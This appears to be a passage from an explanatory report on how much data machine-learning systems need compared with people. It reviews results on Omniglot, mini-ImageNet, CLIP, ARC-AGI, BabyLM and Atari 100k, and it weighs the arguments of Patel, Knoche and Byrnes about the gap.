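4. A simple classifier measures the distance from (3, 6) to each of the five. The first dalmatian is nearest, at 1.4, and the crab comes next, at 2.8, so the classifier answers "dalmatian".

With five classes to choose from, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some sets of five classes are much harder than others, so researchers average over many trials. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used 600 trials, each with 16 test photographs per class.

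### Omniglot

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 examples of each. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released it in 2015 to compare machines with people. In its one-shot classification task, the learner sees one image of a new character and must find that character among 20 from the same alphabet. Models may first train on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

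*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the first three years of results. The table shows the share of answers the models got wrong, broken down by what they had trained on beforehand.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | – | – |
| Bayesian Program Learning (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
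| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical networks (2017) | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network (2017) | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparators (2017) | – | – | 1.5% |

The error rate for people is an upper limit because they answered quickly and were not rewarded for accuracy. They had not trained on the 30 alphabets, but they already had experience of reading and writing.

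Bayesian Program Learning, the researchers' own model, represents each character as a small program for drawing it with pen strokes. It is not a deep network, and it did about as well as people (the paper's discussion gives its error as 4.5% instead of 3.3%). The comparison with the networks is somewhat uneven because this model also learned from recordings of people drawing the characters, while the networks had only the finished images.

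Prototypical networks do few-shot classification by averaging the embeddings of each class's examples and picking the class with the nearest average. Their creators had reported an error rate of only 4.0%, but on an easier test, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets and the network had trained on 4,800 classes. When Lake and colleagues ran the method on the original test, it made about as many errors as the simple network from 2015, and more when it trained on only five alphabets.

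The best network on the original test, from Dileep George and colleagues, roughly halved the 2015 error. Networks had therefore improved, but far less than the published scores suggested. The 1.5% error in the last column is lower than people's, but that network needed rotated copies of every character and random distortions of the images, whereas most people know only one or a few alphabets.

Classification was also only one of five Omniglot tasks. In another, the learner sees one character and draws new examples of it. Judges could distinguish Bayesian Program Learning's drawings from people's only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By 2019, nobody had tried a single network on all five tasks.

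*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that Bayesian Program Learning still held the record on the hardest version of the classification task when no altered copies of the training images were used. In later work on Omniglot, *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) breaks the one available image into parts and generates variations of them to build a fuller picture of the character.

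### Simple classifiers catch up

Most specialized methods of the time used meta-learning, or "learning to learn". The network practises on thousands of small trials like the one with the dalmatian to become good at learning from few examples in general. A much simpler method trains an ordinary classifier on all the available classes, freezes the network, and fits a new final layer to the few examples of the new classes.

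Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches under equal conditions on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small photographs each. They trained the networks on 64 of the classes and tested them on 20 others. The table gives 5-way, 5-shot accuracy for networks with four convolutional layers.

| Method | Previously published | Equal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 51.0% | 62.5% |
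| Simple classifier that compares directions of embeddings | – | 66.4% |
| Matching networks | 55.3% | 63.5% |
| MAML | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| Relation networks | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 68.2% | 64.2% |

In the published results, the simple classifier was 17 points behind the best method. Most of that gap came from a poor implementation. Earlier researchers had trained the simple classifier without augmentation, such as cropping, flipping or recolouring the photographs. (Prototypical networks do better, at 66.7%, if they practise on trials with 20 classes instead of five, but that is still a tie with the improved simple classifier.)

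Meta-learning did worst when the new classes were unlike the old ones. Chen and colleagues trained larger networks on mini-ImageNet's general classes and tested them on bird species, with five examples of each species. The simple classifier scored 65.6%, the best meta-learning method 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. All the practice trials had come from one dataset, so the networks had never been trained to adapt to a different kind of picture.

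In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) built on the simple method by fitting logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to the embeddings of a 12-layer network. This scored 62.0% on mini-ImageNet with one example per class and 79.6% with five. The best earlier method with the same kind of network scored 62.6% and 78.6%. Training a second, identical network to match both the labels and the first network's predictions raised the scores to 64.8% and 82.1%. Networks trained without any labels gave similar results.

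There is still some case for meta-learning. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) added a round of meta-learning to a simple pretrained classifier. On a larger dataset, this helped with one example per class but not with five.

After these results, researchers paid more attention to pretraining and less to the rule for learning new classes. To learn a new class, Tian and colleagues' method keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only a logistic regression on its embeddings. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on whether the embeddings already put similar images close together. The "one-shot" learner got such embeddings by first training on 38,400 labelled photographs, 600 from each of 64 classes. A better few-shot score could therefore mean only that the network had seen more photographs beforehand.

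### ImageNet with few labels

The same issue arises when researchers keep only 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 per class. The network can still train on the other photographs without their labels, so the test measures its need for labels more than its need for photographs.

*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) describes SimCLRv2, a method in which a network trains first on unlabelled photographs and then on the few labelled ones, after which its own predictions serve as labels for the rest. SimCLRv2 reached 76.6% accuracy. In *Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale*, Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022) reached 80%, about the same as Inception-v4, a 2016 network, had achieved with all the labels.

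*Learning Customized Visual Models with Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge* (2023) raised this to 81.6% with a method called REACT, which searches 400 million captioned web images for the 10 million most relevant to ImageNet's classes and trains CLIP further on them. From 2020 to 2023, the error with 1% of the labels fell by about a fifth.

The next table adds two models from *MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024). D2V2-Refined trained only on ImageNet's photographs, without labels, while DINOv2 trained on more than 100 times as many unlabelled images.

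| Model | No labels | 1 label per class | 5 per class | About 13 (1%) | About 128 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2V2-Refined | – | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 83.5% |
| DINOv2 | – | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| CLIP | 75.3% | – | – | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| REACT | 78.1% | – | – | 81.6% | 85.1% |

With one label per class, D2V2-Refined beats AlexNet, which scored 56.5% with about 1,280 labels per class. But D2V2-Refined still trained on all 1.28 million photographs that AlexNet used. Those photographs are also easier to learn from than random pictures, because people picked them for showing one of the 1,000 classes.

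Some of D2V2-Refined's success comes from this match between pretraining and test. Alkin and colleagues also tested models on iNaturalist photographs of thousands of species. Their best model, also pretrained on ImageNet, got only 22.5% right with one labeled photograph per species, 63.5% with five and 76.5% with ten. This test is harder because it has many more classes and finer distinctions between them, but it is also closer to what a field biologist would want.

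CLIP's 75.3% accuracy "with no labels" also calls for caution. The REACT researchers point out that CLIP's makers searched the web for training images using words from WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's classes. CLIP had probably already seen many captioned pictures of most of the classes, which is why adding 13 labels per class raises its accuracy by only 5.2 points.

*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that unlabelled images from the task itself can still help pretrained models, but only with methods designed for such models.

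### Losing the class name

OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP reported that the model's accuracy could fall when researchers gave it one labelled photograph per class instead of the class names. People identifying pet breeds, by contrast, improved greatly after seeing a single example of each.

Results from the REACT paper help explain the drop. A smaller CLIP model scored 68.6% on ImageNet using only the class names. The usual way to adapt it is to add a new final layer with random weights and train it on the labelled photographs, which discards the names. With 1% of the labels, this raised the score only to 70.9%. Using the class names to set the layer's starting weights raised it to 74.3%, so discarding them had lost more than half of the possible gain.

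One photograph of a beagle on a sofa does not show whether the label refers to the dog or the sofa, whereas the word "beagle" sums up what CLIP learned from all its captioned images of beagles. A person uses both the name and the photograph. Similarly, *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the class name as one more example and fits a simple classifier to the name and photographs together. The drop in CLIP's accuracy therefore seems to come largely from how researchers adapted it, and is weak evidence that the model cannot learn from one example.

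### In-context learning

GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, made few-shot learning possible without further training. A user could write three film reviews in the prompt, each followed by "positive" or "negative", then add a fourth. GPT-3 would continue the pattern by supplying the missing word, but it did not retain the examples after the prompt was gone.

This lets anyone set up a new task by typing a few examples, or often just a plain instruction. Before, a programmer had to fit a classifier or fine-tune a network for each task. The first item on Marcus's 2018 list is also weaker now, because today's chatbots can use "schmister" correctly after reading its definition once, as a person can.

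It is harder to tell what the model learns from the examples. GPT-3's training text included many opinions about films, so the three reviews may mainly have indicated which familiar task the user wanted. An invented word with an invented meaning is a better test of new learning, but using a word according to its definition is still a familiar task. Pretraining may have taught the model a general ability to pick up patterns from a prompt, or it may have covered so many tasks that few are new. Scores on familiar tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations, so tests that use material rare in the training data are more informative.

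### Images that are rare on the web

*Roboflow100-VL* (2025) tests vision-language models on object detection, or drawing a box around each object and naming it. The images include X-rays, thermal images and aerial photographs, with objects that seldom appear in web images. The model gets a few example images and detailed written descriptions, much like the instructions for a new human annotator. The best models of 2025 did poorly, so in this setting, learning from a few examples in a prompt did not make up for unfamiliar images.

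REACT had the same trouble on microscope slides of cancer cells. Its web search returned instructional pictures and images from other kinds of equipment, and its accuracy fell below plain CLIP's.

A few examples can be enough if the pretraining used the right kind of image:

- *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) pretrained a model on unlabelled head scans. With eight scans that showed bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled spaces and eight that did not, it detected such bleeding with an AUC above 0.90, close to its result with the full training set.
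- *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) compared models on radar images with 10 to 500 labelled examples per class. One model had seen unlabelled images from the same source as the test. With 100 examples or fewer, it led the next best by well over 20 points.

The advantage in the radar study is probably larger than it would be with a new radar system, because the pretraining images came from the same collection as the test images. It is still a real improvement for anyone who has few labels and plenty of unlabelled images of the right kind.

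General pretraining alone does not guarantee that a model will learn well from few examples. *Does It Depend on the Split?* (2026) tested how well models identify tree species in satellite images. With 343 labelled images, a frozen DINOv3 scored 0.329 (macro F1) and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 0.320. With 3,312 images, both scored 0.506. DINOv3, a 2025 model, was not clearly more label-efficient than ResNet-50, a 2015 design, at any amount of data, although fine-tuning DINOv3 might have changed that.

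### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, who had spoken of diminishing returns in 2017, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns tasks that its developer could not prepare it for. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

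*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a task in which some red boxes turn blue, depending on how blue lines extend across the grid. The rule could be that a box turns blue if a line goes through it, or that it does so if a line merely touches it. The examples fit both rules. Most tasks are less ambiguous, but a solver always needs some sense of which rules are more natural.

The table shows how scores developed. Contest entries have far less computing power than commercial models, so the two are not directly comparable.

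| Version | Date | Solver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the 2024 contest | Best earlier entry | 33% |
| 1 | December 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| 1 | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| 2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24.0% |
| 2 | 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| 2 | 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
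| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI-specific harness | 99.9% |

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described version 1 as still unbeaten after five years. It credited the rise to 55.5% partly to test-time training, in which a network trains further on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve, and partly to programs that use a neural network to guide their search for a rule. Soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 did much better, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) concluded that progress had required more than making existing models bigger and that researchers needed a harder test. The 98% for Gemini comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

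Version 2 has the same format but combines more rules in each puzzle. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best systems of 2025 worked in a loop, proposing a rule, checking it against the examples and revising it until it fitted. Poetiq's loop cost $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Such systems learn from few examples but make up for it with a lot of computation, which works because they can check their guesses and so don't need the first one to be good.

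*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* argues that these puzzles belong to computer vision. People see boxes and lines, whereas a language model usually receives the grid as a string of numbers. The paper's image network solved some very hard puzzles but failed some that people find easy. If the argument is right, some of the language models' early failures came from not recognizing the shapes, and some of the later gains may come from reading grids better. Those failures and gains would be weak evidence of how well models infer a rule from three examples.

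Version 3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) measures learning efficiency by the number of actions a player needs, which allows direct comparison with people. People can solve all the games, but the best model at release scored 0.37% in the first edition of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and 0.50% in a revised one.

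GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can still see of its earlier moves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the harness behind the 99.9% uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier moves, while the standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The foundation therefore uses the standard harness's score, 62.7%, for comparisons. The 37-point gap suggests that many of the failures on the standard harness came from losing track of earlier moves, and that Astra could work out the rules when it had a better record of those moves.

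The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months is strong evidence against a general standstill. It is weaker evidence that models learn better from few examples. The test puzzles are hidden, so a model cannot simply memorize the answers, but a company that knows the format can produce any number of similar games for training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on version 1 and 0.37% on version 3, which suggests that a high score on one version may carry over very little to another. The version 3 games also require exploration and a long memory, so this is not a clean comparison, but a general ability to learn new rules should have produced a higher score.

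Readers cannot tell from published scores how much a model was trained on a test's format. The fairest measurement would come on the day a new format is released, before developers can prepare for it. Version 3 came close to this in March 2026, although a preview had been out since July 2025, and the models available that March failed almost completely. A fourth version with another new format would show whether Astra's successors can learn new kinds of task or have only learned these games.

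## Comparisons with human learning

Companies train language models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and self-driving cars have covered far more miles than any learner driver. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child needs fewer than 100 million words to acquire language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, and that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

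Samuel Knoche collected many of the figures for machines in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 LessWrong post. He lists recent open models with training sets of 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software. The driving ratios in the table are based on a learner who averages 30 miles an hour and so covers 600 miles in 20 hours of practice.

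| Skill | Person | System | Ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language by age 12 | 100 million words | 15–40 trillion tokens | 150,000–400,000 | Everything the child sees, touches and does |
| Language by adulthood | 200 million words | 10–100 trillion tokens or more | 50,000–500,000 or more | The same, plus the model's much wider knowledge |
| Driving, Waymo | 20 hours | 200 million miles | 330,000 | The learner's first 16 years; Waymo's simulated miles |
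| Driving, Tesla | 20 hours | 10 billion miles | 17 million | The learner's first 16 years; how many of the miles Tesla trained on |
| The strategy game StarCraft II | Under a year of play | 13,300 years of play | Over 13,300 | The player's earlier experience of games and of life |

The StarCraft figure is Knoche's estimate for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program. AlphaStar first learned from about 18 years' worth of recorded human games, then played against copies of itself until it reached the game's top league.

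These ratios do not measure sample efficiency, because the person and the model end up with different abilities. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can write code and answer questions about medicine and law, which few 12-year-olds can do, so some of its data went into abilities that most children lack. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to match only what a 12-year-old can do.

The driving ratios shrink a great deal if the learner's earlier life counts as training. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Assuming an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 6.7 million hours, 70 times as long, and Tesla's for about 330 million, 3,600 times as long. Patel includes those 16 years and still finds a difference of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times. That range fits Tesla's miles, but it fits Waymo's only if Waymo's billions of simulated miles count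 too.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

A fairer comparison gives a model about as many words as a child gets. The BabyLM challenge has done this every year since 2023. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the text that the organizers supply, which includes 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories and 22 million from film subtitles. Teams can use other text if they stay within the limit.

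The best-known test in the challenge, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several years. Of the models it covers, GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 challenge, scored highest.

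| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Adults, judged individually | – | about 90% |
| Adults, judgements combined | – | 96% |

The adult scores are a reasonable standard for children too. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. GPT-BERT came within a few points of individual adults after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, so on this test the gap in data between people and networks is far smaller than 100,000 to one.

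More text may not close the remaining gap. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that some models trained on 100 million words scored about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on thousands of times more text. Basic grammar seems to need fairly little data, at least as this test measures it.

The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Children learn this even though they seldom hear such sentences. On a test of rarer constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. On the part about forming questions, even models trained on 50 million words barely beat guessing.

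Language models trained on 100 million words know little about the world. According to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the best score in the 100-million-word category on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, was 59.5% when the paper came out. Models choose between two options on EWoK, so guessing would score 50%.

In-context learning hardly appears at this scale either. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to give the models their tasks in a prompt but found that the models could not learn reliably that way. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the number of words a 12-year-old has heard. Today's chatbots therefore seem to be capable of in-context learning because they were trained on far more text than any child hears.

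Even these comparisons favour the models in two ways. A child hears each sentence once, while a BabyLM model may go through its text up to ten times, so a model given 100 million words can process a billion. The 2023 and 2024 contests had no limit on repetition, and the organizers added one partly because well-funded teams gained from repeating the text more often. Also, only a third of GPT-BERT's training text came from the official collection. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so GPT-BERT may have indirectly picked up some of what that model had learned.

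Researchers in the challenge have also tested whether children learn quickly because adults speak to them simply. The evidence so far is against this, at least for language models. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Presenting easy sentences before hard ones did not consistently help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, since a good model of a child should learn better from what children hear. But the transcripts contain only words and leave out what children see, such as the ball a parent is often holding when saying "ball".

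### One child's view

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a network some of that missing context. A child in Australia wore a head camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of the child's waking hours, to train the network to match what adults said with what the camera showed at that moment.

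The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. It picked the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67%. With new pictures of single objects on a plain background, the network scored only about 35%. Simple associations were enough to learn many of a child's early words, but the network did not apply those words well to unfamiliar examples. The researchers did not give the child the same test, so the study does not measure how far the network was from human performance.

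In the 2024 and 2025 BabyLM challenges, none of the entries trained on both images and text beat the organizers' own models. The 2025 contest received only one such entry, and the organizers then dropped the category. Charpentier and colleagues warn that the way the organizers supplied the images may have held the teams back, so the results are weak evidence that training on images does not help.

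### Two hours of Atari

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in a game. Atari 100k tests how well a program learns from little experience. The program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action repeats for four frames, so this is about two hours of play per game.

Researchers usually convert each game's score to a common scale:

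normalized score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human player gets 1. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a program that its makers call superhuman after two hours of play. Knoche gives its mean score as 2.43 and its median as 1.29.

The program learns a model of the game that predicts what will happen after each action. Before it acts, it uses this model to try out possible moves. It also revisits old games and uses what it has learned since to work out better moves, so it can learn from the same two hours of play many times.

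A few games account for much of the high mean. In Asterix, the program scored about 62,000 points and the human player about 8,500. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any points, the program scored 100 and the human about 70,000. The program beat the human in 15 of the 26 games. In nine, the human beat every deep learning program in the paper's comparison.

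Steven Byrnes, who researches how the brain learns and what this implies for AI, objects that the "two hours" figure leaves out most of the training. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned from 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how the program learns. People can also rehearse in their heads, but Byrnes points out that they pay little attention to their surroundings while doing so, and the time they spend rehearsing is part of their lifetime.

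How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a robot whose joints wear with every attempt, two hours of real practice and a thousand hours of simulated practice are much better than a thousand real hours. But if we are asking whether the program learns as much from each experience as a person does, the simulated practice should count. The same objection applies to the BabyLM models that read their text ten times.

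### Prior knowledge

People come to a new game knowing that keys open doors and that falling off a ledge is bad. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game and made versions without the familiar cues. Some versions replaced the objects with plain blocks, or used a patterned background to hide which surfaces a player could use. Others made things that worked alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side.

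Hiding all the main visual cues at once raised the time people needed from under 2 minutes to over 20. They began to move almost at random, and many resorted to memorizing sequences of moves. A learning program designed to seek novelty was tested on a smaller game. It did about equally well with and without most of these cues, but it slowed down when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

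In this game, familiar cues made people at least ten times faster. Prior knowledge probably helps even more than that, because even without those cues the players knew how to work the controls and expected objects to stay where they were. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) wrote general assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a program by hand, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people. Their program was not a deep network, so the result shows that the assumptions are useful but not that a network could learn them.

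Patel replies that prior knowledge cannot explain why models still need so much data after pretraining. A trained programmer does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each skill they want a model to learn. The comparison is a little uneven because, as Knoche notes, models can also pick up an unfamiliar programming tool from its documentation. The expert examples are for tasks that models must do reliably without such help.

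Byrnes and Knoche disagree about what the driving case shows. Byrnes accepts that a teenager's life experience makes the raw comparison unfair. But he argues that if a general learning program could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, somebody would have built one, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and two years is still hundreds of times more than 20 hours.

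### The senses

A child takes in 100 million words along with constant sights, sounds and touch. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, after allowing for the overlap between them. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child gets 15 times as much data as the model.

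Patel also includes the senses but reaches the opposite conclusion because he estimates a person's total input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By that estimate, the model would have at least 100 times as much data in most cases. Patel and Knoche disagree because they convert visual input into an amount comparable with text in different ways. Much of what the eyes send is nearly identical from one second to the next, and Knoche's figure does not account for all of that repetition. Nobody knows how much new information the stream contains, so neither total settles whether the model learns from more data than a person.

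Patel has a better argument that does not depend on the conversion. Blind people miss most of this data, and deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may take in far less than 200 million words, yet both have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point and adds the example of people who are both deaf and blind. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* agrees that sensory data cannot be crucial, although it notes that such people may do much worse at language tasks.

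This is strong evidence that people do not need the full volume of visual data. It does not show that they could do without the senses, since a deaf and blind child still touches objects, moves around and perceives what happens through other senses. People may learn more from a little experience of that kind than from a great deal of video.

People also choose what to look at and ask about. In theory, a learner who always picked the most informative example would need far less data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says this could account for the entire gap, but that what children actually choose does not look especially informative.

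### Evolution and the size of the brain

Some people count evolution as the brain's pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold what a model learns in pretraining, since the largest models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, or two bits, which makes about 0.75 gigabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain.

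The genome is too small to pass on knowledge in bulk, but it could still supply a few very useful assumptions. "Objects keep existing when hidden" takes much less space than a billion memorized facts. The genome could also specify what the brain finds rewarding, and Patel himself thinks evolution may have found good settings and learning goals. Agents with a built-in reward for novelty eventually beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a larger Atari test, including some that require long exploration.

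Brain size is an easier explanation to test. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is worth about one parameter, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is 20 to 30 times as large as those models. Larger models need less data, but the Chinchilla formula implies that even an infinitely large one would need about one-seventh as much as a model with the usual balance of size and data.

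Size may matter more for driving, because the network has to run on a computer in the car. Knoche calculates that the 16 gigabytes of memory in one widely used Tesla computer could hold at most 32 billion parameters, which makes the brain more than 4,000 times as large. A bigger network would save the most data in a case like this, where a small network is trained on a huge amount of data. Tesla could test a bigger network in a data centre without fitting it into a car, but no such result is available to show how much data it would save.

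### A missing algorithm

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much better learning method than any current system. He guesses that once researchers find it, they could train a system with human-level abilities on a single gaming graphics card. Knoche thinks known methods, including learned models of the world, replay of past experience and machine-written training text, would close most of the remaining gap. In Knoche's view, researchers have not combined them at scale because collecting more text has been cheaper, and most of these methods save data by using more computation.

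The best evidence for Knoche's view comes from games. Besides EfficientZero V2, it includes Dreamer 4, a 2025 program that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game itself. It did much better than earlier methods that used 100 times as much data. But Knoche acknowledges that nobody has built a general world model that would let a language model learn this way across all its tasks.

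For language, the measured savings are small compared with the gap. A larger model gives a sevenfold saving, and Kim and colleagues found a roughly fivefold one. Multiplying the two counts some of the benefit twice and still gives only about 35, compared with a raw ratio of at least 150,000. To explain the rest, Knoche has to rely on the senses, inherited assumptions and the model's wider knowledge, whose contributions nobody has measured. Knoche is right that the raw ratios exaggerate the difference, but has not shown that the remaining difference is small.

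### Whether the gap is narrowing

Atari games provide the clearest evidence that programs now learn more from each example. DeepMind's 2015 program DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compares DQN with the first version of EfficientZero, which used 500 times less data.

| Program | Play per game | Mean | Median | Games in which it beat the human |
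|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 38 days | 2.20 | 0.96 | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 | 14 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |

If DQN and the first EfficientZero are treated as about equally good, the amount of play needed to reach that level halved roughly every eight months for six years. Neither program was first trained on other games, so pretraining cannot explain the gain. Over the next three years, progress measured by the number of games won was much smaller, although the same amount of play produced better scores. Byrnes's objection still applies, because some of the reduction in play came from replay and planning.

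The BabyLM results show a similar pattern at a slower pace. With 10 million words, the best BLiMP score in Bazin and colleagues' review was 73% for a model from 2021, 80% for the 2023 winner and 81% for the 2024 winner. In 2025, the organizers retrained the 2024 winner under the new limit on repetition and used it as the standard to beat. Charpentier and colleagues report these averages over the language tasks:

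| Words of training text | Best version of the retrained 2024 winner | Best 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| 100 million | 63.0 | 58.4 |

Only four teams entered the larger category that year, and the 2024 winner had an advantage because its score was the best of six from three versions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that progress stopped, but it also doesn't show that the gap with people narrowed in 2025.

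The 2026 results are incomplete. In the 10-million-word category, a model from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* scored 72.3% on BLiMP and ranked 8th of 127 entries at the time of writing. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that one retrained version of the 2024 winner scored 71.7%. These scores are not comparable with the 81% above, because the retrained model used different text and had a limit on repetition. *Looped GPT-BERT* also describes a model that scored 71.2% with well under half as many parameters, which reduces the model's size but not the amount of data it needs.

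For the largest language models, the raw gap with children has widened. In their report on the first BabyLM challenge, Warstadt and colleagues put the models' training data at 1,000 to 10,000 times a child's words, whereas the training sets that Knoche lists are at least 150,000 times as large as a child's. The models have also become far more capable, so the wider gap does not mean that they learn less from each example. Companies add text as long as it helps, so the ratio could keep rising even if methods improved.

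Patel argues that these models improved mainly through better data, citing an estimate that freely available models lag the best commercial ones by only four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training methods that way, so better methods should have produced a longer lag. But competitors can also learn methods from published papers and from people who change jobs, so a short lag is weak evidence either way. A better test would be to train models with each year's leading methods on the same fixed text, as BabyLM does, but with billions of words instead of millions.

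## Expert surveys and the record of forecasts

To say that deep learning is slowing is usually also to predict something, and several of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### Announcements of a slowdown

Gary Marcus made the best-known claim of a slowdown in March 2022, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. That year, a PhD student in machine learning argued on LessWrong that the field had used up its "noob gains", a weightlifters' term for the quick progress beginners make. In late 2024, Reuters and The Information reported that the leading companies were getting less out of larger models. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* reviewed both reports soon afterwards.

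| Claim | Made by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models may be near diminishing returns in reasoning | Marcus, 2022 | Wrong |
| Size alone won't make models trustworthy | Marcus, 2022 | Mostly right |
| Deep learning is not about to replace radiologists | Marcus, 2022 | Right |
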